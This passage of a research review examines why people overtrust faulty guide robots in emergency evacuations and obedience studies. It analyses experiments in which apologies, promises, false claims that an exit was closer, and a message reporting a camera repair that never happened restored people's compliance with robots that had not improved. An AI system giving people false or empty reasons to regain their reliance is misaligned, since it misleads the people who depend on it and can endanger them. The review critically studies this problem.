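After the 2016 experiment, most participants said they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could program it to lead people astray. Wagner similarly says in the Georgia Tech press release that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do". Penn State's *CAREER*, which describes a later project on preventing overtrust in emergencies, also attributes overtrust to unrealistic expectations about what a robot sees, knows and can do.

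People can accept that a guide robot navigates badly and still reasonably think it has better information than they do about a fire. A robot that belongs to the building might receive data from the smoke detectors showing that the fire is behind the front door. Its trouble finding a meeting room is little evidence against such a link.

If this is why people follow, they should defer most when the robot could know something they don't, and least when they know the answer themselves. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) looked at a case in which people might be expected to know the answer. In an online study, 176 people watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a robot with an animated face that manages a family's health records. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to log it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 pm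 and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the time as 5 pm. Participants had to decide what they would do as the user.

Of the 176 people, 113 (64%) would have taken the medication at 4 pm, as the robot suggested, and 53 would have waited until 5 pm. The rest gave other answers, and one of them would not have taken it at all. Wang and colleagues then asked what had most likely caused the disagreement.

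| Most likely cause, according to the participant | People | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| The robot was wrong or had malfunctioned | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Most people who followed the robot did not think it was faulty, and about half of them blamed the user for the mistake. This suggests that they complied as much from self-doubt as from trust in the robot. People who followed the robot rated its reliability and competence at 4.68 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 among those who kept to the user's memory, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the model's terms, those who followed the robot may have lowered their opinion of the alternative without changing their opinion of the robot.

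Wang and colleagues describe the results as a tendency toward overtrust. That seems too strong for the sample as a whole, because nothing in the video shows that the robot was wrong, and a written schedule is usually a better guide than memory. The term better fits the 28 people who suspected a malfunction or someone else's interference but would have followed the robot anyway. Even they may have thought that taking a pill an hour early would do no harm.

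The study is weaker evidence about knowledge than it looks. The memory belonged to a fictional user, and people probably discount a stranger's memory more easily than their own. Participants also chose a time before explaining the disagreement, so some may have blamed the user because they had just sided with the robot. Asking half the participants to explain the disagreement first would show how much the order matters.

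The study also varied how much the robot explained. When it only repeated the time, 50% of participants blamed the user and 69% followed the robot. When it gave details from its records, 22% blamed the user, 35% thought that someone else had changed the schedule, and 59% followed the robot. The difference in how many followed it could be chance. People seem more inclined to doubt themselves when a robot gives no reasons, but the study doesn't show that they obey it more.

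The results from the simulated office don't fit this explanation well. The robot there could equally have known where the fire was, yet three-quarters of the people who had seen its detour ignored the robot. Perhaps they didn't feel they needed its information because a marked exit was in view. Researchers could test the explanation by telling half of the participants in a staged fire, when they arrive, that the robot has no map and no link to the alarms. If those participants followed it as readily as the others did, it would be unlikely that they were following it for its knowledge.

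### Treating the earlier error as irrelevant

In 2016 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote a blog post about the fire experiment, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*. Several of the 54 comments disputed that the participants had been irrational. One reader noted that the robot's sign read "Emergency Guide Robot" and argued that, since there was no emergency when it got lost, it had failed at a job it was not built for. Another compared it to satellite navigation, which can get one route wrong and the next one right. A third replied that both jobs were guiding, and that if a coffee robot spilled iced water over you, you would want to know why before you asked it for coffee.

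Wagner and colleagues object that most participants recognised the robot's mistake, but people can notice a mistake without thinking it matters for the next task.

The explanation is less convincing for the follow-up conditions. When the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room, an experimenter apologised and told the participant that it had broken down again. This made the fault sound recurring, and so hard to regard as irrelevant to an evacuation. People could have assumed that somebody had since repaired the robot, as another of Schneier's readers suggested, because it was lit up and pointing by the time of the alarm, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they did.

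Participants seemed to question the robot when it made errors during the emergency. We would expect this if people discount errors from a different task, but only a few participants saw the robot make errors during the emergency.

The on-screen experiments count against the idea that people treat a robot's detour as irrelevant if it happened before the alarm. If they did, the detour should reduce compliance much less than a failure in an earlier emergency. In the simulated office, where the robot took its detour on the way to a meeting, the share of people who followed the robot was 47 percentage points lower than after good guidance. In the emergency maze, where the robot had already failed in one emergency, the gap was 45 points. The two experiments differ in many ways, but neither gives any sign that people forgave the detour because it came before the fire. The change of task alone therefore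 probably doesn't explain why people forgave the detour in the building.

The reader who raised the point about the sign also proposed the right test: make both situations emergencies. A robot could lead people the wrong way in a fire drill, then offer to guide them when a second alarm went off later in the session. If nearly everyone still followed it, the irrelevance of the earlier failure could not be the reason. But a second alarm within the hour would make almost anyone suspect a set-up.

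### Stress and narrowed attention

Wagner and colleagues are more interested in the possibility that adrenaline makes people fix on the most obvious way out and ignore the rest. Earlier research found that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, possibly because of stress hormones. In that corridor, the most obvious way out was the one the robot was pointing to. If this explanation is right, the robot's record would make no difference because nobody would consider it.

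This accounts well for the main result, that people followed the unreliable robot as often as the reliable one. It also fits the surveys, in which few people had noticed the exit sign, and the simulated office, where most people who left the robot used a marked exit in plain view.

The stress explanation is less convincing. Participants gave the fire low scores for realism, and some said they did not feel in immediate danger, so fear is unlikely to be why they followed the robot. Nayyar and Wagner also note that, contrary to common belief, people in real evacuations tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm and orderly way. Calm people can still be stressed, but they are not following the nearest instruction out of panic. The question was still open eight years after the fire experiment. In the abstract of a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) describes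 the work as a study of whether people follow a robot in an evacuation that induces stress.

People's attention can narrow even when they are not afraid. A robot with glowing arms is the most visible object in a dim, smoky corridor. One of Schneier's readers, who had been through an evacuation exercise in similar smoke, thought the robot's upper lamps would dazzle people while its lower ones lit only a patch of floor and left the walls dark. If so, people followed the robot because they could see little else, and a bright lamp over the front door might have drawn them just as well.

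Either version raises doubts about whether trust was involved. Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, say a situation demands trust only if the person has another option whose outcome does not depend on the robot, like the known door worth 6 in the example. A person who sees only the robot's route has not chosen between options, so following it is compliance and may not be trust or overtrust.

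In the 2016 experiment this can't have been true of everyone, because participants had walked in through the front door not long before. Some may have forgotten it in the confusion. Others may have remembered it but chosen, possibly wisely, not to use it because they thought the smoke had closed it off. One of Schneier's readers gave this second explanation, noting that people are taught all their lives not to walk into smoke. Both groups would give the same answer to a question about the exit sign, so researchers would need to ask whether people had thought of going back and, if so, why they didn't.

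An experiment could separate stress from visibility by varying both. Some participants would leave the room after an alarm and smoke, and others after a polite announcement that the session was over and the building was closing. In each group, half would see an ordinary exit sign over the known door and half would see a large flashing one. If the flashing sign led people to stop following a faulty robot in both groups, the problem would be visibility. If people ignored the sign only when the alarm was sounding, stress would be the better explanation. Holbrook and colleagues' virtual-reality set-up already records where people look and how far their pupils widen, so researchers could use it to check whether those who follow the robot ever saw the other exits.

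### Authority and the robot's role

The researchers first guessed, in the press release, that the robot had become an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. The experimenters had told participants to follow the robot, which had an official-looking sign. People can keep deferring to someone in such a role despite mistakes, as employees do with an incompetent manager. Deference would explain why the detour made little difference to whether people followed the robot.

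To test how much authority a robot can have, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, had people do the boring job of renaming computer files under the direction of either a human or a robot. The human was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The robot was a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid with a child-like voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. According to the experimenters' account in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), when someone tried to stop, the robot or the actor asked them to continue because the experiment needed more data. If they insisted on stopping, the demands became firmer, and the fourth and last was that the experiment required them to continue. The researchers had expected people to obey the actor and more or less ignore the robot.

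IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that a robot kept 46% of people renaming files for 80 minutes after they had indicated that they wanted to quit. A human kept 86% going, according to Vice's *A robot made me do it*. Some people tried to avoid the task or argued with the robot, then carried on, often reluctantly. They did not keep renaming files because they believed the robot was reducing their risk, so their compliance involved hardly any trust.

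A later study in Poland found a smaller gap. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, gave people a similar job, changing file extensions, under a human or a Pepper, a humanoid about twice as tall as the Nao. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the human, and people worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had a robot give the orders in a version of Milgram's experiment, with an actor as the supposed victim. Science in Poland reports very high obedience among both the 20 people who took orders from the robot and the 20 who took them from a professor. With groups this small, even if everyone had obeyed the professor, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least five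 people had defied the robot.

A robot can hold authority over people, though in the file-renaming studies it held less than a human did. None of these robots had failed first, so the studies help to explain why people comply with robots in general but leave open whether a robot's authority survives an error. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and the robot stood in for the experimenter, so its authority may have come from the experimenter. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* fits this explanation. It found no effect on obedience from the robot's type of body or from how autonomous people thought it was, and suggests that the authority people saw in the robot may matter more.

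Borrowed authority would explain the 2016 result. The experimenters had asked participants to follow the robot and had not said that the request ended at the meeting-room door. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot stood in for whoever had given that instruction. The simulated office result is also consistent with this explanation, since participants there knew they could take any path.

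A robot with more authority doesn't always get more compliance. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment by Shane Saunderson in which a robot was more persuasive when it was less authoritative. In the authoritative role, it persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. At the Harvard dormitories, people who opened the door seem to have thought little about the robot's authority. Booth told Robohub that only one person stopped to consider whether it had permission to go in.

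Experimenters could easily test whether the robot borrows its authority from them by telling half of the participants, on arrival at the meeting room, that the robot's part in the study was over and that they should find their own way out when they had finished. If far fewer of this half followed the robot in the fire, the experimenters' authority would account for much of the original result. To test the robot's own authority, Schneier suggests finding where it ranks among other figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit, a woman in a business suit and an obviously panicky student. Each of them would first have to get lost on the way to the meeting room. If people stopped following the student and the businesswoman after the detour but still followed the man in the hazmat suit and the robot, that would be good evidence that a guide's role can keep people following it despite its mistakes.

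### Politeness and physical presence

People may also go along with a robot because ignoring it feels rude. In the University of Toronto's account, Saunderson says that when robots present themselves as human-like social agents, people "play along with that sense of humanity" and treat them much like a person. Most people would hesitate to walk away from a human guide who was holding out an arm to them, even if the guide had taken a wrong turn earlier. If so, a robot's errors would lower people's opinion of it without making it easier to ignore, which is roughly the pattern at Hertfordshire.

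A robot's physical presence should strengthen the effect, since it is easier to be rude to one on a screen, as Bainbridge and colleagues' experiment with the books suggests. That would help explain why most people in the simulated office would not follow the robot after it took a detour, while everyone in the real corridor still did.

But physical presence can't be enough by itself. Only about 12% of people followed the physical robot's guidance in Boukas and colleagues' evacuation. Most people who were alone walked past the TurtleBot at Harvard, even though it said "Please!" *Please Continue, We Need More Data* found no effect of embodiment in a task where the robot gave orders for a long time, which is where one would expect an effect. The 2016 robot was also an unlikely thing to be polite to, since it had a sign and two lit arms on a wheeled base and was closer to a traffic signal than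 to a person.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of politeness from that of visibility. The robot could point to the back exit and then switch off, or drive away in another direction, leaving a lit arrow that points the same way. People have no reason to be polite to an arrow, so if they followed it as often as they followed the robot, neither politeness nor the robot's continued presence would explain much of the result.

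### Confidence that the experimenters would allow no harm

The strongest objection to the 2016 experiment is that participants felt safe. They had signed up for a university study and expected the university not to put them in danger. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. One of Schneier's readers found it suspicious that an emergency guide robot first appeared just before an emergency, and would have followed it to complete the scenario. In the last row of the table above, a person who thinks there is a 5% chance that the fire is real takes almost no risk by following a robot they know to be bad. This person trusts the experimenters and doesn't have to overrate the robot to follow it.

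If nothing is at stake, the robot's record doesn't matter, so this explanation correctly predicts that the 13 people who had seen it get lost would follow it as readily as the others. It would also explain why many of the visitors at Hertfordshire complied.

Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment seemed realistic. If people followed it only because they realized the fire was fake, those who found the experiment realistic and had watched the robot get lost should have refused, but none did. At least some participants must therefore have had another reason to follow it.

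Because of the ceiling effect, the evidence shows little more than that. The sceptics may have followed because they felt safe and the believers because they saw no other way out, and the totals would be the same. Realism scores were low overall, so there may have been few believers among the 13. If there were four, for instance, all of them could have followed even if as many as 60% of such people would refuse. A participant could also rate the scene as realistic but feel safe, taking the smoke for a real but minor fire down the hall.

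A better reply comes from the on-screen experiments. The people in the simulated office were at home, in no danger, and knew that their choice would not affect their pay. If feeling safe were enough to make people follow a bad guide, they should have been the most likely to follow it, but only 24% did. People who feel safe have one less reason to refuse, but they still need a reason to follow, so the people in the corridor must have had one.

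Participants may have followed the robot because they wanted to be good participants. A person who has accepted $10 and knows that an experimenter is close by may want to do what the researchers seem to expect, and the robot's arms made it clear which way participants were expected to go. People at home had no experimenter nearby to please, and they had permission to go where they liked. So a modified version of the objection remains, that participants were cooperating with the researchers by following the robot.

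The later evacuation with 112 people doesn't settle whether taking part in a study makes people more compliant. The participants, whom *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* calls unsuspecting, didn't expect the alarm, but they too knew they were in an experiment with a robot. Their robot had also made no mistake. The dormitory study avoided the problem because the people at the door had not volunteered for anything. Most of those who were alone refused the plain robot, as one would expect if taking part in a study makes people more compliant. Their refusals don't prove it, since they had no emergency and little reason to help.

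Finding out why people comply requires observing a faulty robot outside a study. An office could use a guide robot to take visitors to their meetings for a few weeks, long enough for the staff to see it get lost now and then. It could then include the robot in a routine fire drill. The staff would know the building and would have no researcher to please. They might well guess that it was a drill, as people usually do, so we would learn little about fear from the test. But if they still followed the robot past the door they use every day, the reason could not be confidence in an experimenter or a wish to help one.

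## Apologies, explanations and warnings: what raises or lowers compliance

In the simulated office, the robot lost most of its followers after a single detour when the alarm went off. Robinette, Howard and Wagner used the same office to test whether displaying one sentence could get people to follow the robot again. This is a form of trust repair, a statement or act meant to restore trust after a failure. Trust repair is useful if the robot has been fixed or the failure was a fluke, but if the robot is still a bad guide, a successful apology leads people to follow it again. A message would improve calibration only if it helped people tell a robot that will guide them well from one that won't.

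### One sentence from a robot that got lost

The robot displayed its message in a speech bubble either when participants reached the meeting room, just after the detour, or after the alarm had gone off, when they had to choose an exit. The early messages were "I promise to be a better guide next time" and "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." The late ones were nearly the same, but the promise referred to "this time". One group instead saw a claim about the exits, "This exit is closer", and another saw an empty speech bubble, which tested whether any message would work just by drawing attention to the robot.

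The group sizes, p-values and totals that Robinette and colleagues report for their 319 participants imply these counts for the robot that had taken a detour:

| Message | When it appeared | People who followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Promise | Just after the detour | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Apology | Just after the detour | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Empty speech bubble | During the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
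| Apology | During the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Promise | During the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |

A robot that had gone straight to the meeting room kept 71% of its followers, so the late promise offset the whole effect of the detour. Neither early message significantly increased following compared with a silent robot. The groups were small, though, and when the two early messages are combined, the difference from silence is close to significant (p = 0.06), so they may have helped a little.

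The empty speech bubble is a tougher comparison than silence. The early messages did no better than the empty bubble, but the late promise and the claim about the exit clearly did. The late apology's lead over it could be chance (p = 0.06). *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) summarises the experiment as 40% of people following the robot after an early apology or promise and 79% after a late one. However, 79% fits the late promise alone, and the figure is 70% when the late apology is included.

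The 2015 experiment did not test whether it matters what the robot blames. Wagner's slides, which cover a larger series with 844 participants, include two apologies, one blaming the robot's own camera and the other blaming programmers for supplying the wrong map. In both, the robot said that the problem was now fixed. The slides also add a second statement about the exits, saying that the other one was blocked, but they don't give a conclusion about which kind of blame worked better. Results from other research are mixed. *I don't believe you* (Sebo, 2019) cites earlier findings that apologies repair trust better when they accept blame than when they shift it. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside causes worked best.

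None of these messages made the robot a better guide. It had no new map or sensor when it promised to improve, and the exit it called closer was about as far away as the marked one. Participants accepted the claim without checking it. They came to no harm because the robot's exit was real, but in the emergency maze, the robot that failed once failed again in the same way. A well-timed promise there could have persuaded people to follow it again and be "killed". The office experiment shows that a late promise raises compliance, but it can't show that trust became better calibrated, because the robot gave the same guidance after every message.

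### Why the moment matters

Robinette and colleagues had expected timing to make no difference. Only a one-question survey and a short paragraph about the fire separated the two moments, and the researchers had excluded anyone who could not identify the message afterwards, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that a promise about "next time" is unconvincing because there may be no next time, whereas "this time" commits the robot to something specific. That would explain the effect of timing on the promise better than on the apology, whose wording hardly changed and whose timing made no significant difference (p = 0.09).

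Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment online with 558 people and varied the circumstances. The table shows how many followed the robot.

| Version | Early message | Late message |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, as before | 23% | 70% |
| Emergency, with a shorter survey beforehand | 33% | 58% |
| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

The first row confirms that timing matters (p < 0.001). The second row tests whether an early message loses its effect over time. With less time between the message and the decision, the early message did slightly better and the late one slightly worse, but either change could be due to chance.

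The last row is the most informative. When the researchers asked people to leave the building without an emergency, the gap between early and late messages shrank from 47 percentage points to 8, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Nayyar and Wagner suggest that people under time pressure decide based on only a few cues. A message that appears next to the robot at that moment is hard to miss. This fits the idea that narrowed attention led people to follow the robot in the smoky corridor. However, the version without an emergency also had no visible countdown, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fire from that of the countdown.

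The promise worked better than an empty speech bubble, so getting people's attention isn't enough by itself. People also seem to need time to read. When the late message stayed up for five seconds, 68% followed the robot, compared with 53% when it stayed up for three. Nayyar and Wagner take this as evidence that people must absorb the message, but the difference between three seconds and unlimited time is not statistically significant.

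Both experiments probably overstate how much a message would affect a whole crowd. Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 people, about 45% of those with otherwise valid data, because they failed a check on what the message had said. In a real building, people who had not taken in the apology would also be choosing exits.

### Reasons that carry no information

The claim that an exit was closer gave people a reason to follow, even though it was wrong. An older experiment suggests that a reason may not need any content. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. Sometimes the person added that they had to make copies, as anyone at a photocopier does. For a small favour, this empty reason worked about as well as a real one. They called such reasons "placebic" and argued that people often respond to the form of a request without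 thinking about its content. For a larger favour, the empty reason worked no better than none, which suggests that people do think when more is at stake.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, brought this idea to the simulated office in 2020. They reused the 2019 test in which a crowd ran the other way. Without a message, 12% had followed an escorting robot after it drove in a figure of eight. The researchers now gave about 60 people each one of four messages:

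- A bare invitation to follow the robot, which 22% accepted.
- The invitation with the reason "because I am a robot", which 25% accepted.
- The invitation with the reason "because I am an emergency robot", which 32% accepted.
- The invitation with the reason "because I know the closest exit", which 44% accepted.

Nayyar and colleagues conclude that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow a robot, but they acknowledge that this effect was not statistically significant. The fairest comparison for an uninformative explanation is an invitation with no explanation, and the number of people who followed differed by only two between these groups. Being invited at all seems to have increased following, but even that is uncertain because the group that received no message came from a different experiment.

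The substantive reasons worked better. Saying it was an emergency robot gave the robot a claim to authority, and saying it knew the closest exit gave it a claim to knowledge. Participants in the fire experiment may have assumed it had both anyway. When the robot said it knew the closest exit, people were almost as likely to follow it as to follow the crowd. But both exits were the same distance away, so the most persuasive explanation was again false. Across the four messages, 47% of people said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 38% believed it would find an exit quickly.

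Adding detail to the explanation didn't raise compliance in a second experiment with 116 people. The robot either said briefly that it knew the closest exit or explained at length that it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find a clear one. After the long version, 39% of people followed the robot, against 42% after the short one, and the long version delayed people by about seven seconds. Like apologies, these explanations raised compliance with a robot whose past performance didn't justify it. Nayyar and colleagues expect empty reasons to be more influential in a real evacuation, but the photocopier result for larger favours would suggest the opposite.

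### Sad faces, excuses and denials

More recent studies mostly measure how far trust recovers and rarely examine whether it should. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work, fetching foam bricks for a wall and counting the remaining bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

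Most of the recovery came from questions about how the robot communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This makes sense, because an apology is evidence of good communication but little evidence that the robot can count. An average of the two ratings still rises, though, so a worker who relies on it may give the robot a task it is bad at.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment where 164 people checked the work of a virtual robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. After a mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. According to Webb and colleagues, none of these strategies ever restored trust to its original level. This may be a good outcome, because the robot kept making mistakes and full trust would have been misplaced.

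Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, come closest to showing what repair can cost. Sixteen people each made 60 decisions about delivering medicine in a simulated hospital. They could send a robot, which succeeded 75% of the time, or steer one themselves. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery always earned 30. On average, then, sending the robot was worth

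0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

which is less than half the value of doing the job by hand. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be the better choice.

The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state (here, high or low trust) from a series of choices. People in the high-trust state nearly always sent the robot, and those in the low-trust state did so about half the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. People in the high-trust state stayed there 88% of the time after a denial, the highest rate of the four responses, and 67% of the time after an apology with a promise. Of the four, only the long explanation had a noticeable chance of moving people from low to high trust, at 10%, compared with 21% for a successful delivery.

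Mangalindan and colleagues present the long explanation as the most effective way to repair trust, but under the experiment's scoring, people whose trust it restored became more likely to make the worse choice. One long explanation said that a staff member had cleaned the robot's camera and that the mistake wouldn't happen again, yet the success rate stayed at 75%. The researchers advise against denial when the robot is at fault, and the same objection applies to an explanation that reports a repair nobody has made. The ranking of the four messages is tentative because the study had only 16 people and no group that saw a failure without a message, but the scoring makes the danger of restoring trust unusually clear.

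### Transparency and stated limits

After the fire experiment, Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that preventing people from trusting rescue robots too much might now matter more than finding out whether they would trust them. Naderi and colleagues call attempts to reduce trust "trust dampening", such as having a robot state its limits or show how confident it is. In principle, a confidence score could reduce both overtrust and undertrust, because people could follow the robot when the score was high and look for another way out when it was low. This works only if the score is accurate, and a robot that was lost but had not detected the error would still show high confidence.

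Evidence that warnings change behaviour is scarce. The video of the pet feeder failing, for instance, did not significantly change how often people checked on the cat. The University of Manitoba's *Communicating Robot Capabilities with Labels* lists a 2025 prototype by James Berzuk and James Young for labels that warn of a robot's hazardous capabilities, much like the chemical warnings on packaging. Aroyo and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise when they trust a machine too much, and want designers to counteract robots' tendency to seem more human than they are. These proposals are reasonable, but the robot's behaviour in the moment could still outweigh a label or a lesson.

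Researchers have done more testing of transparency, where a robot explains its actions and where its information comes from. Transparency doesn't reliably lower trust. Webb and colleagues describe work by Kox and colleagues in which more transparent explanations made trust higher and steadier. In the 2025 healthcare-robot study, showing people the robot's records changed how they explained the disputed medication time but didn't significantly change whether they followed the robot.

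One possible reason is that the transparent robot said the new time had come from an iPad on the family's shared account. So people knew who might have changed the schedule, but not whether 4 pm was right. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference in any of five trust ratings, including the rating of how transparent the robot was (p = 0.75). If people did not see the robot as more open, the study is weak evidence about the effects of openness.

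Wang and colleagues suggest that following an automated system takes less effort than questioning it. If so, a transparent robot should do more than give people information to assess. It could tell the user that the record conflicts with their memory and suggest checking the prescription. To find out whether this improves calibration, researchers would need to include cases where the robot was right and cases where it was wrong, then see whether people followed it more often when it was right. A single dispute with no known answer can't show this.

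### Robots that decline

A robot can also prevent misplaced compliance by refusing to act. If a guide robot that had lost its way said it could not lead anyone out, people would have nothing to follow. Designers may hesitate to build such a robot because refusing could make people trust it less later, when they need its help.

Webb and colleagues measured how a robot's refusal to help affected trust in a firefighting game with 38 players. Halfway through, the player called for help with a fire and the robot refused because it had to help someone leave the building first. It gave half of the players this explanation and told the others only "I'm busy". It returned after 30 seconds. Trust, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from about 8 to 4.3 without the explanation and to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it (p = 0.03).

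The explanation was true and the robot had done nothing wrong, so this recovery probably brought trust closer to the level the robot warranted. Few other results in this field look like better calibration. However, Webb and colleagues did not test a poor explanation, which might have restored trust just as well. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire were also less encouraging, falling by about six points in both groups between the start and end of the game.

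The refusal was about the robot's priorities, whereas a guide robot that said it was lost would be admitting that it lacked an ability. People might then doubt everything else it does, or they might be more willing to believe it when it says it knows the way. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the game could not show whether they would otherwise have stopped relying on it.

### Recognising overtrust as it happens

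A robot that could tell when someone trusted it too much could warn only that person. Most experiments measure trust with a questionnaire afterwards, which would be too late in a fire. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers very rarely assess trust from behaviour in real time, and suggests using cameras, motion sensors and microphones to do so. The delivery study shows that a computer can estimate trust from a series of choices, but it used 60 decisions from each person, while someone leaving a burning building makes one or two.

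Knowing how much a person trusts the robot is also not enough to identify overtrust. Someone who follows closely behind a robot may be overtrusting it or may have judged it correctly, and the two would look the same on camera. To tell them apart, the robot needs an estimate of its own reliability in that building at that moment. If the estimate is good, announcing it to everyone might work better than looking for the people who have misjudged the robot.

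Wagner's project on preventing overtrust in emergencies addresses several of these problems. According to Penn State's *No Time to Explain*, the US National Science Foundation is funding it with $500,000 from June 2021 to May 2027. Wagner's group aims to find out how an ambiguous situation and recent experience with a robot lead people to trust it too much, and to use the data to predict when someone's trust is likely to be miscalibrated. The group also plans to develop ways for robots to detect overtrust, and to test whether commands and explanations can correct it during an evacuation.

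The published results so far deal mainly with how people move. The grant supported the evacuee model by Nayyar and colleagues and *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (2023). A robot might use the evacuee model to notice that someone has slowed down or turned away, but the model doesn't estimate trust. No published experiment from the project appears to show a robot detecting overtrust and reducing it. Penn State's *Wagner receives funding to investigate overtrust with autonomous vehicles* reports that Wagner has separate US Air Force funding to study overtrust in autonomous vehicles and robots.

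The project includes developing robots that assert authority, which could work against the rest of the plan. Authority would help when a robot has the right route and people are ignoring it to follow a crowd. But in the simulated office, a robot gained followers by calling itself an emergency robot just after it had driven in a figure of eight. Unless a robot can detect when it is lost, sounding authoritative will make its mistakes more dangerous.
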